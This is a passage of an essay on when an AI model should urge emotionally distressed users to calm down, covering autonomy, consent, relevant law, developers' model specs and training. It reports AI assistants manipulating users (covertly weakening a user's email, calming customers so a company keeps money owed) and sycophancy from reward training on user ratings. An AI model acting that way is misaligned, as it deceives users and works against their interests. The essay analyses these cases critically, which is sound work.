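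Suppose instead that he has never hurt or threatened her, but she panics whenever he comes home in a bad mood because her father used to hit her. Much of her fear may come from the past, and a therapist could help her with it. The assistant still shouldn't tell her she is safe. Gondolf and Heckert (2003), in *Determinants of Women's Perceptions of Risk in Battering Relationships*, suggest that women may pick up subtle cues and draw on experience they aren't fully aware of. She may have noticed something about this man that she can't yet explain.

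She might also say that she is shaking too much to use the phone. Breathing slowly for a minute could help her make the call without changing what she believes about her partner. Suggesting that he is probably just stressed at work would calm her by making him seem less dangerous, with no evidence that he is. So the assistant can suggest slow breathing straight away, but it would need to know much more about him before suggesting that he is less dangerous than she thinks.

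### Who gains from calm

People around this woman may have their own reasons for wanting her to be calm. Mills (2019), in *Family Abuse and the Pressure to Forgive*, argues that people sometimes press victims of family abuse to forgive because they want to avoid uncomfortable blame or estrangement. Archer and Mills describe families in which everyone else is responsible for not setting off one volatile member, who benefits from the arrangement and never has to learn self-control.

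Companies can benefit in a similar way. Suppose the employee writes the midnight email using an assistant the employer provides. The manager had promised the promotion to whoever sold the most, the employee sold the most, and the company allows ten working days for an appeal. The assistant suggests the managers may have based the decision on length of service. The employee feels better, lets the matter drop, and misses the deadline. This conversation would count as a success in most of the chatbot studies, because they measured how people felt afterwards.

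An adviser working for the employee would treat the resignation and the appeal separately. The employee can wait to resign until they have another job, but the appeal is urgent, so they should write down tonight exactly what the manager promised and when. They can delay resigning and write this down while still angry, and the anger may help them finish the appeal.

The conflict is easier to see when money is involved. Suppose a company keeps charging a customer $40 a month for six months after they cancel a subscription, $240 in total. Its chatbot says it understands how frustrating this must be and offers a $20 voucher. If the customer calms down and accepts, the company keeps $220. If 300 such customers do the same, it keeps $66,000 and records 300 conversations that ended pleasantly.

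Srinivasan thinks people treat anger as the enemy of reason because doing so benefits those it threatens. This is hard to prove about a whole society, but in the case of the $220, anyone can check who benefited by seeing who kept the money.

Calming down can serve the customer's interests as well as the company's. Someone who is shouting may have to slow down before they can give an account number, and human staff shouldn't have to put up with abuse. But whether the customer has good reason to be less angry depends on whether the company deals with the complaint. An apology with a full refund puts most of the wrong right, while an apology in place of the refund leaves the customer with as much reason to be angry as before.

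### Before calling an emotion unwarranted

To judge the customer's anger unwarranted, an assistant would have to know what the customer believes happened, whether it did happen, whether it was wrong, and whether the anger is out of proportion. The moral question can be as hard as the factual ones. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, points out that judging whether anger is apt requires an independent view of what counts as a wrong. Almost everyone agrees that charging for a cancelled subscription is wrong, but people disagree about whether long service should count for more than sales. An assistant that called the employee's anger unwarranted might simply be taking the employer's side.

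To judge whether fear is warranted, the assistant would need to know what could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Even a 5% chance that someone's partner will try to kill them is a good reason to be afraid, though the same chance of rain is not.

An AI assistant usually hears only one side of a story, so it often can't tell whether an emotion is warranted. It can still say when the emotion would be warranted, as in "If your manager promised you the job, you have every reason to be angry." It shouldn't treat the anger as a mistake just because it doesn't know whether the manager made the promise.

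Sometimes the assistant does have the facts. Suppose the account shows that the customer cancelled one subscription but forgot they had a second, and the $240 was for the second one. In Srinivasan's terms, the anger is "excused but inapt", because the customer had good grounds for believing something false. The assistant can show them the second subscription and offer to cancel it. Most people would be less angry once they had seen it, without being told to calm down.

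## Autonomy and consent

The customer who sees the forgotten second subscription calms down because of a fact they can check. An assistant that urges them to calm down tries to get the same result through pressure. Premise 4 of the argument for urging suppression is that this pressure is permissible.

### Persuasion, manipulation and paternalism

Autonomy means governing one's life by values and reasons one accepts as one's own. Persuasion preserves autonomy by giving people reasons they can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses their judgement, though philosophers disagree about how. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how someone decides. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from standards the manipulators themselves accept.

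Suppose an assistant quietly picks cheerful topics to calm an investor who seems far too frightened. Noggle would not call this manipulation, because the assistant aims to bring the fear down to a fitting level. Susser and colleagues would, because the investor can't see what the assistant is doing. Their account suits an AI assistant better, because the assistant often can't tell how much fear is fitting, and an investor who knows what it is trying to do can correct it.

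Paternalism means interfering with someone for their own good without their consent. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two kinds in *Harm to Self* (1986). Hard paternalism overrides a choice even if the person is competent, informed and calm. Soft paternalism interferes only if the choice isn't voluntary enough to count as the person's own, or just long enough to find out whether it is. John Stuart Mill's example is someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn them. A bystander may pull them back, since they presumably don't want to fall into the river. If it turns out they know the bridge is unsafe and still want to cross, a soft paternalist would let them, but a hard paternalist would still stop them.

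Feinberg was writing mainly about laws, which can force people to do things. An assistant's words can't stop the employee from sending the midnight resignation email, but they can show the same attitudes.

| Strength | What the assistant might do at midnight | How it affects autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | "Your employer may not let you take this back." | Persuasion, if it is true. Picking only the facts that favour waiting would be manipulative. |
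| Offering | "I can help you work out what you'd live on, if that's useful." | Leaves the choice open. Repeating the offer after a refusal turns it into pressure. |
| Recommending | "I'd wait until morning, when you can talk to someone who knows the company." | Persuasion, with a protective aim that the employee can see and reject. |
| Urging | "Please don't send this tonight." | Close to soft paternalism while it is unclear whether the employee means it, and to hard paternalism once it is clear. |
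| Covert steering | Writes a deliberately weak paragraph, so that the email no longer seems worth sending. | Manipulation, even if the motive is kind. |

### Anger and settled values

Feinberg's list of things that make a choice less voluntary includes ignorance, pressure from others, and passing states such as exhaustion, drunkenness and rage. Suppose the employee has said for years that they would never leave a job without another one to go to, and tonight they want to for the first time. If they send the email, they abandon that plan on an hour's impulse and may be unable to undo it in the morning. A friend who says "not tonight" is then defending the employee's own values, and silently correcting the email's punctuation instead isn't obviously more respectful.

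Feinberg thought that the more harmful and irreversible a choice's effects might be, the more voluntary the choice should have to be. At midnight, resigning therefore calls for more care than ordering expensive shoes, which an employee can send back.

English employment law makes some allowance for resignations made in anger. In *Omar v Epping Forest District Citizens Advice* (2023), an appeal tribunal held that a resignation depends on whether a reasonable employer would have understood, at the time, that the employee really meant it. A resignation shouted in a quarrel may fail that test, but a carefully edited email would probably pass. An assistant that improves an angry employee's resignation email could therefore weaken a protection the employee might otherwise have had.

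This argument supports delay but not suppression, because waiting a night helps to show what the employee wants, and pressing them to stop feeling angry does not.

The argument also assumes that the employee's calm judgment reflects what they really want. Some people have wanted to leave for years but found the nerve only when they got angry. Calm people can also misjudge their future feelings. The economist George Loewenstein describes a "hot-cold empathy gap", in which people in one emotional state underestimate how differently they will feel in another. A calm employee may underestimate how miserable next month's meetings will make them. The assistant can ask, "Had you thought about leaving before today?" If the employee has been planning to leave for months, that is a good reason to stop pressing them.

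The assistant also gets only the employee's side, and only a little of it. A longtime friend may know that the employee regrets every angry email, or puts up with bad treatment for far too long. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may have some of this information, but its record will be skewed if the employee mostly consults it on bad days.

A widely used model that always says "sleep on it" pushes all its users in one direction. A friend with the same habit influences only a handful of people, and other people have friends who say "good for you, go". Suppose a million people a year ask the model for help with an angry resignation, and its urging leads 2% of them, or 20,000 people, to stay when they would have left. If three-quarters of them are better off, the other 5,000 are stuck in jobs they should have quit. Employers might also feel less need to treat people well if fewer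 employees quit.

An assistant that polishes every resignation letter without comment also has a habit that reaches a million people. A company can study and correct one model's habit, which nobody can do with a million friends. The size of the audience is therefore a reason to prefer help that leads different people to different answers. Telling employees to calm down pushes them all the same way, while asking whether they had thought of leaving before today may slow down someone acting on impulse and reassure someone with a plan.

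### Three versions of the midnight email

#### No request for help with feelings

In the original case, the employee asks only for a sharper last paragraph, and the assistant should write it well. In the same reply, it can mention that the employer may not let them take the resignation back, suggest saving the draft until nine, and ask whether they had thought about leaving before today. It can do this without judging how angry they are or whether their anger is justified. It should not withhold the paragraph until they answer, because that would use their request to pressure them.

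Suppose the employee replies, "No savings, rent's due Friday, I don't care." This shows that the stakes are high and that the employee isn't weighing them. The assistant may urge them once to wait, openly and with a reason: "Please don't send this tonight. Waiting until tomorrow only delays you by nine hours, and if you change your mind, you'll still have the job that pays your rent." If they answer that they understand and have decided, the assistant should stop, because continuing would treat a clear refusal as another symptom of anger.

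The assistant has no such case for urging them to stop being angry, and they didn't ask for help with that.

#### A request made now

Suppose the employee writes instead, "I'm so angry I'm going to regret this. Talk me down." They have asked for pressure, so the assistant can be firmer. The employee may be too angry to make a sound decision about resigning and still be able to give valid consent to a slow walk round the block. On Feinberg's sliding scale, agreeing to the walk needs far less calm reflection than resigning does, because the walk risks almost nothing and the employee can stop at any moment.

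Asking for help calming down doesn't mean the employee has agreed to every method, such as the assistant making up excuses for the manager. They can also withdraw the request. If they say after ten minutes that they feel clear and want the paragraph, the assistant should give it to them, along with anything they still need to know about resigning.

Sometimes a person may ask for help suppressing an emotion. Suppose the employee saves the draft and writes again at 8:50 the next morning. They are seeing the manager at nine to ask about an appeal. They are afraid they will shout, and they want the assistant to make them promise to keep a straight face. People can hide an emotion well when asked, and the employee needs to do it for only ten minutes. The assistant may urge it: "Keep your voice level until you're out of the room. You can be as angry as you like afterwards." It should also suggest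 taking notes, since people tend to remember less of what they hear while hiding a feeling. This advice is only about how to behave in the meeting and leaves open whether to resign.

#### An instruction from last month

In the third version, the assistant can send emails for the employee. A month ago, after a bad exchange with a client, the employee told it, "If I ever try to send an email when I'm angry, stop me." At midnight they tell it to send the resignation.

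People call this kind of arrangement a Ulysses contract. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tighten the ropes if he begs to be freed. The arrangement works because he chose it himself, foresaw what he would want to do, and set a clear point for the crew to untie him, when the ship was out of range.

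Some psychiatric patients make similar plans. A person with bipolar disorder may ask in advance to be treated during a future manic episode, even if they refuse treatment at the time. Tania Gergel and colleagues reported in 2021 that 82% of 565 people with bipolar disorder who commented on the idea supported it. Most of these supporters said their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. In Britain, gamblers can use a service called GAMSTOP to bar themselves from gambling websites for six months, a year or five years. They can't cancel early, and nobody has to judge whether they are acting on an urge.

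The employee's instruction is much vaguer than any of these. It doesn't mention resignations, and they may have been thinking only of rude replies to clients. They also didn't agree that the assistant could overrule them if they changed their mind. So the assistant should quote the instruction back to them and ask whether they still want to send the email. If they do, it should send it. They could send it from their phone anyway, and the assistant would be taking more authority than they gave it if it disobeyed a clear order because of an ambiguous old one.

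A better instruction would be, "Hold anything I send my manager between ten at night and seven in the morning. If I cancel this at night, the cancellation takes effect at nine in the morning." The assistant then doesn't have to detect anger. It can hold the email until morning even if the employee protests, because they agreed to this in advance. It must tell them why the email hasn't been sent and when they can release it, and must not blame a technical fault. It should still send a warning that someone is in danger or a complaint due that night.

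### Who may cancel, and what consent requires

A delayed cancellation leaves the angry employee the final say but keeps them from using it when they are angriest. Immediate cancellation would reduce the commitment to a reminder, while a ban on cancelling could trap someone whose circumstances have changed. The employee should be able to end the arrangement immediately during the day. They could also name a friend who can release an email early, though the friend would then learn about it. The employer shouldn't have any say, even if it pays for the assistant, because it may gain from holding back a complaint. The assistant also shouldn't extend the hold just because the employee still sounds cross at nine.

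The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* is a useful model for defining valid consent, although lawmakers wrote it for a different purpose. Under the Act, a licensed therapist who records or transcribes a session needs the client's consent before using AI to help with records and similar tasks. Consent must be a clear written agreement that is informed, voluntary, specific and revocable. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI among unrelated matters doesn't count, nor does closing a pop-up or agreeing because of deception.

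By this standard, a sentence about "wellbeing features" in a sign-up form wouldn't allow an assistant to hold anyone's email. The employee would need to know which messages the assistant will hold, for how long, and what happens if they object. They should agree while calm and without pressure from an employer. The assistant could show them an example: "On Tuesday at midnight you tell me to send this, and I refuse until seven. Is that what you want?" The arrangement should expire after, say, three months unless they renew it, since people forget what they agreed to.

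The definition requires consent to be revocable but doesn't specify how quickly revocation must take effect. A delay of a few hours seems reasonable for an email but would be unacceptable for someone who wants a device removed from their body.

### Children and people with impaired capacity

If a 15-year-old is about to post a furious message quitting the swimming team, an assistant can press for delay more readily than it would with an adult, because children have less experience of how such decisions turn out and less often meet Feinberg's conditions for a voluntary choice. Children's ability to decide grows gradually. Since the *Gillick* case of 1985, English law has allowed under-16s to consent to medical treatment if they understand enough about what it involves.

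None of this makes it safer to urge a child to suppress a feeling. A child who is scared to go to training may have a coach who hurts them, and "try not to worry about it" could persuade the child to keep quiet. The assistant should ask what has happened and help the child tell an adult they trust. A parent's permission doesn't make it safe either, since the parent may be the person the child fears. A parent can reasonably set a rule that holds a young child's messages overnight, but this isn't a Ulysses contract, because the child didn't make the commitment.

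Strong emotion doesn't by itself take away an adult's capacity to decide. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales, people lack capacity for a particular decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it, or communicate a choice. The law presumes that they have capacity, and an unwise choice doesn't prove otherwise. If the terrified daughter in the hospital corridor can repeat the surgeon's main points and compare them, her fear is no reason to take the decision away from her.

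People can also lose the capacity to make a decision without being distressed. Someone in a manic episode may feel wonderful about resigning to start an airline, and an assistant that looks only for anger or fear would miss the problem. An assistant can't assess capacity from a few messages, but if someone seems confused, very drunk or manic and is about to do something irreversible, it can suggest waiting and contacting a person they trust. If they named someone to contact while they were well, that choice deserves more weight than a hurried "yes" now.

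### The law in December 2026

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, Illinois or California specifically addresses telling a user to calm down, but several restrict things an assistant might do before or after giving that advice.

#### The European Union

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers harmful systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Anger isn't on that list, but the ban could still protect an angry user who is a child or deep in debt.

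Taylor Wessing's *Prohibited AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists two exceptions to the manipulation ban, for legitimate medical or psychological treatment and for common, lawful business practices. According to *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory text, medical or psychological treatment must follow the law and medical standards, for instance on explicit consent. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, calls for a case-by-case assessment.

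In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026), the European Commission considered chatbots that offer companionship or help with mental health, and concluded that the most harmful could already fall under the two bans. A chatbot marketed as treating a specific condition would probably also count as a medical device. Most other self-help chatbots don't fit any of the Act's current high-risk categories, and the Commission decided to monitor them before proposing changes.

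The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work and in education. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces the wording, which exempts systems intended for "medical or safety reasons". AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, and the Commission's non-binding guidelines both describe the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions. The guidelines also exclude general monitoring of stress at work from the medical exception. Under them, an employer's assistant may infer anger from what an employee types, but not from the sound of their voice.

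Outside workplaces and schools, emotion recognition counts as high-risk, and whoever uses it must tell the people exposed to it. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*), so they don't apply yet. The bans have applied since February 2025, but a year later no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

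#### Illinois and California

In 2025 the Illinois General Assembly prohibited anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The Act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health, and "improve" could cover a great deal. But the Act exempts public self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. It also bars licensed therapists from letting AI detect clients' emotions or communicate with them therapeutically, which includes reassuring someone in distress. That rule applies to therapists, so it doesn't cover a general assistant that comforts an angry employee.

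It is unclear whether an app counts as self-help material if it avoids the word "therapy" but takes users through eight weeks of exercises for their temper. Nevada and Utah also passed laws on AI and mental health in 2025.

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, regulates "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) expects the definition to cover many general-purpose models because it depends on what a system can do rather than what its maker intends. CalMatters (2025) names ChatGPT as an example.

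SB 243 requires companies to tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Companies must also maintain a protocol for suicidal users that includes referring them to a crisis service. If the employee writes, "I'd rather die than go back there," the protocol may apply, and a referral matters more than the last paragraph. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

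In September 2026 California enacted SB 1119, a law for children also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Most of its rules for chatbots start on 1 July 2027. The law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to treat a child's mental or behavioural health, unless regulators have approved it for that purpose (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*). Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop it from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging the child from telling a suitable adult about a safety concern.

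These rules should allow an assistant to say "Wait until tomorrow before you post that", but might not allow "come and talk to me whenever you feel like this". They could affect adults too, because a company that doesn't determine its users' ages must give everyone the children's protections. SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, such as reminding them every three hours to take a break. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so those duties appear to lapse six months before their replacements begin.

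| Law | "You sound angry. Wait until morning," typed to an adult | What the law could catch |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | Allowed, since the advice is open and unlikely to cause significant harm | An assistant designed to calm workers covertly until they miss an appeal deadline, if the loss is serious enough |
| EU ban on emotion recognition | Allowed under the Commission's guidelines, even at work | A workplace assistant that infers anger from a voice or face |
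| Illinois therapy law | Probably allowed as ordinary advice | An app that offers anger therapy with no licensed professional conducting it |
| California SB 243 | Allowed, though the law probably covers the assistant | A companion chatbot with no protocol for suicidal users |
| California SB 1119, from July 2027 | Allowed, even if the company treats all its users as children | A chatbot that tries to treat a child's anger or encourages the child to depend on it for comfort |

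California's two chatbot laws don't cover some of the products whose owners gain most when users stay calm. SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service, such as the one that offers $20 to a customer who is owed $240. SB 1119 excludes chatbots that a company provides only to its own staff for work. Anyone harmed by these chatbots would first have to realise that being calmed had harmed them, and then rely on ordinary consumer or employment law.

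## Training, testing and limiting the behaviour

Because the law leaves so much open, whether an assistant tells people to calm down depends mainly on the developer that trains the model and on the operator. The operator is the company or person that builds a product on the model and gives it instructions.

### What developers ask of their models

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its assistant Claude. Anthropic uses the document in training. They want Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wants, but "without being paternalistic or dishonest". In one example, a user says their boss will fire them unless they fix some code. Claude might notice the user's stress and decide for itself whether to address it.

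Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user insists on fixing a bug in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should then try to do it the user's way. In the midnight resignation example, Claude could warn the employee that quitting looks risky and would then sharpen the last paragraph. It couldn't quietly write a weak one, because Askell and Carlsmith rule out giving poor work while implying it is Claude's best.

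In their view, relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, it should provide that support while showing that it cares about them having other sources. The employee might endorse having had help with one furious email, but not being unable, a year later, to get through a bad meeting without consulting Claude.

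Regardless of an operator's instructions, Claude should by default never psychologically manipulate users against their own interests, for instance by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions. None of these passages mentions suppressing emotions. Together they rule out covertly calming people or talking down to them, but Claude could openly and kindly urge someone to stop being afraid without clearly violating any of them.

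OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values, including human agency and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model supports human agency when it leaves people better able to understand their situation, make their own choices and act on them. It acts with care when it considers the situation of everyone its work affects, follows social and professional norms, and works reliably. OpenAI also wants less sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. Users can ask its model, GPT, to take their side, but GPT shouldn't assume they want this just because agreement would please them. If the furious employee asks "Am I right to quit?", GPT shouldn't treat their anger as a request for agreement.

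OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of the five values. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as understanding what people actually want instead of following instructions word for word. That could allow GPT to guess a great deal about what an angry person wants, but *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that limits such guessing. In it, OpenAI observes that "on reflection a user might regret sending an angry email". GPT may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help them think, but it may not treat its own prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made.

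That passage supports asking the employee whether they had thought about leaving before today, but not blocking the email on a guess. It doesn't settle whether GPT should ask the employee to hide the anger, stop feeling it or wait a night. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. The angry email becomes a difficult case if the manager did break a promise, or if the employee has sent such emails before and never regretted one.

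OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style so that GPT's manner can adapt to each person's preferences. Earlier versions covered traits such as expressing empathy and rational optimism, according to *SpecEval* (2025). An angry user may well prefer an angry-sounding assistant. GPT could join the employee in swearing about the manager and still warn against resigning tonight, but people can easily miss a warning in a message that otherwise sounds encouraging.

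KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under the new guidance on memory, GPT shouldn't turn a request made in one situation into a lasting preference unless the user says so. If an employee once wrote "talk me down", GPT shouldn't assume they want that every time they sound cross.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Urging someone to suppress a feeling appears to be such a situation. But even explicit instructions don't guarantee that a model will comply. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and *SpecEval*, which tests models against their own developers' documents, found significant gaps.

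### How training can push either way

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of how it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI started with a model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tuned it on examples of ideal responses. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, the developer's systems score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

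In April 2025 OpenAI released a model update, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI reported that the updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One of the changes was a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

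For example, suppose trained graders score two replies to the employee from 0 to 10 for how much they would help, and users score the same replies for how much they like them.

| Reply to the midnight email | Graders' score | Users' score |
|---|---|---|
| "They don't deserve you. Send it." | 4 | 9 |
| A sharper paragraph, plus a question about savings | 7 | 5 |

If only the graders' scores count, training favours the question about savings by three points. If users' ratings count for half, training favours "Send it" by 6.5 to 6. "Send it" scores higher whenever users' ratings make up more than about 43% of the total.

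The timing of ratings makes this worse. The employee taps thumbs-up at five past midnight, while still furious, and any regret comes the next morning, when nobody asks for a rating. A later rating might not solve the problem. In a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its replies higher than those of a less agreeable model.

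Training for warmth can do similar damage even without user ratings. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained five language models to reply more warmly, then tested them on tasks that included factual and medical questions. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals and were more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. This trade-off would badly hurt the daughter in the hospital corridor, who needs both kindness and accurate figures. Developers might avoid some of the trade-off by deliberately training for both.

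Sycophancy persisted in 2026. Willison quotes a finding from Anthropic's study of people seeking personal guidance that Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic singled out these two subjects as exceptions. In a conversation about a relationship, Claude hears only one partner's account, so it can easily agree with the user with little basis.

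If a developer penalises every reply that goes along with an angry user, a model can avoid the penalty by telling everyone to calm down, including people with good reason to be angry. In March 2026, OpenAI set out to reduce ChatGPT's use of "Stop. Take a breath.", which may have arisen this way, though that is a guess.

Training a narrow habit may also have wide effects. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help with emotional topics, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might learn to put covering itself ahead of meeting people's needs. They present this as Anthropic's current understanding, not an experimental result. A model that learns to write "calm down" at every sign of anger might similarly come to treat feelings as an obstacle to clear away before the real work starts.

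### A candidate policy

Developers therefore need to train assistants to respond with more discernment than simply agreeing with people or soothing them. The procedure below is one candidate. The assistant follows it while doing what the person asked, so the investor still gets instructions for selling.

1. Check for danger. If someone's life or safety may be at risk, help with that first, and be as direct as necessary about what to do.
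2. Validate the feeling, if the person has expressed one. When the facts are uncertain, make the validation conditional, as in "If they promised you that, no wonder you're angry." Don't endorse the plan along with the feeling.
3. Ask what the feeling is about. One question is usually enough, and none is necessary if the person has already explained or if the answer couldn't change the advice.
4. Offer help that suits the answer. Labelling may help someone who can't tell what is upsetting them. Reappraisal makes sense if their interpretation conflicts with known facts, and delay if the action can wait but can't be undone.
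5. Urge a delay, once and with a reason, if the stakes are high and the person doesn't seem to be weighing them.
6. Urge suppression only if the person has asked for that kind of help, needs only to hide the emotion, can stop hiding it within minutes or hours, and won't conceal a danger or a wrong from anyone who could help.

The employee who wants to keep a straight face through a ten-minute meeting meets all the conditions in step 6. The woman who wants to stop fearing her partner meets only the condition that she asked. If he is dangerous and in the house tonight, hiding her fear from him may help keep her safe. But that falls under step 1, and the assistant would be helping her get away or get help, not decide calmly whether to stay.

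Most conversations would not reach step 6. Suppose a tenant writes, "My landlord has STOLEN my $900 deposit. Help me write a review that ruins him." Nothing in the message suggests danger, so the assistant can reply that losing a deposit unfairly would make anyone furious, ask what reason the landlord gave, and offer to draft a review that sticks to what happened.

If the tenant answers that the landlord charged for cleaning, but photographs show the flat was spotless, the anger fits the facts. The assistant can then be most useful by helping the tenant claim the $900, and the anger may keep the tenant going through the paperwork. If the tenant answers, "He says I never paid the last month's rent, and I suppose I didn't", the landlord may be entitled to the money, and a review that accuses him of theft could be false. The assistant can explain that in two sentences, and it doesn't have to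 tell the tenant to calm down in either case.

### Objections to the policy

A model trained on an ordered procedure can end up following it mechanically. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to rules, because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, but they accept rules where mistakes are so serious that predictability matters most. By that reasoning, developers should train the danger check almost as a fixed rule and the later steps as a default order that the model can depart from. For example, the daughter has an hour, so the assistant may need to give her questions for the surgeon before asking her any of its own.

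The danger check will also make mistakes. Lv and colleagues tested how well nine models sorted users' situations into five levels of crisis. The best was right 72% of the time in English and 77% in Chinese, while the worst was right 42% and 34% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a check this unreliable should normally lead to a direct question, such as "Are you safe right now?", rather than a refusal or a page of warnings.

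Some people will find even one question intrusive because they came for a review or a paragraph. Askell and Carlsmith list lecturing, unnecessary caveats and condescension about people's ability to make their own decisions among the faults they want Claude to avoid. If a user ignores the question, the assistant should drop it and finish the task.

A more troubling objection is that validation may intensify the feeling it acknowledges. Lv and colleagues describe a test scenario in which a woman cooks a candlelit anniversary dinner and her husband comes home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. The Chinese model Doubao replied that he could remember a colleague's occasion, "yet somehow forgot your most important day". Lv and colleagues praise the reply for expressing hurt she hadn't put into words. But Doubao had no information about why he was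 late. If she was wondering whether to leave him that night, the reply strengthened the case for leaving without adding any facts. "That sounds like a lonely evening" would have acknowledged her hurt without blaming him.

Others will think the policy too timid, because a panicking investor may read every fact the assistant offers, sell anyway and spend years wishing that someone had been firmer. Step 5 would have allowed the assistant to be firmer about waiting, and there is no good evidence that pressing the investor to suppress the fear would have worked better. Developers would have good reason to widen step 6 if a trial found that urging people to put fear aside improved their decisions when the fear was misleading and didn't harm them when it was justified.

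### What operators may instruct

Operators can alter much of this behaviour. Askell and Carlsmith allow them to limit or adjust Claude's help, but not to turn Claude against the basic interests of the people it is talking to. Applied to emotions, that principle would sort some invented instructions like this:

| Operator and instruction | Should the assistant comply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A bank: "Don't discuss emotional topics." | Yes, but it should tell users that it can't help with this, and still give emergency information if a life is at risk | Users can look for help elsewhere |
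| A shop: "Stay polite when customers are angry." | Yes | This governs the assistant's manner and asks nothing of the customer |
| A broker: "Suggest a pause before a client sells everything." | Yes, if it explains that the broker asked for this and lets a client who insists go ahead | A pause may help the client, but the broker may also earn more if the client stays invested |
| A shop: "Calm customers down and mention refunds only if they insist." | No | It withholds information that customers need to protect their money |
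| An employer: "Persuade staff that their complaints are overreactions." | No | It would make the assistant argue against employees without knowing whether they are right |

Askell and Carlsmith give an instruction much like the bank's as an example of one that Claude should simply follow, because it has a plausible business reason and little potential for harm. The instruction could still do harm when people use the assistant at their worst moments, so the duty to give emergency information must still apply.

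In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI gives developers who build on its models broad latitude, partly because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will lose out in an open market. Competition does little to protect employees from an employer that wants fewer complaints, because they can't switch to another company's workplace assistant as a shopper can switch shops.

OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models for large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left these red lines unchanged. Using a model to calm thousands of customers so that they give up refunds they are owed would seem to cross them. But in the 2025 version, OpenAI promises to be open about the important rules behind a model's behaviour only for its own consumer products. It encourages other companies to do the same but doesn't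 require it. An employee might therefore never learn that their employer had told the assistant to discourage complaints.

A stricter rule would require operators to disclose any instruction to change how users feel. A crisis service might have good reason to keep the details of its script private, but it could still tell people what the script is for. An employer probably shouldn't give an instruction it would be embarrassed to show staff.

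### What current benchmarks measure and omit

Developers improve what they measure, but the available tests don't measure whether an assistant urges people to suppress emotions for better decisions. Lv and colleagues wrote 480 test items in English and Chinese, based on a psychological theory that treats emotional intelligence as a set of abilities. They scored models against correct answers on recognising and predicting emotions, judging crises and knowing what is socially appropriate. For supportive conversation, including how well models helped people regulate emotions, they compared replies in pairs and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess.

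Models often ranked differently on the two kinds of score. On the English items with correct answers, GPT-5 averaged 54% and the Chinese model Kimi-K2 averaged 47%. But in English conversation, Kimi-K2 won almost 99% of its comparisons with GPT-5, excluding draws. Lv and colleagues found that models good at recognising emotions often fell back on stock phrases and lists of solutions. They suspect that training on human feedback teaches models to imitate the language of empathy, but they couldn't test this because they compared finished models rather than training methods.

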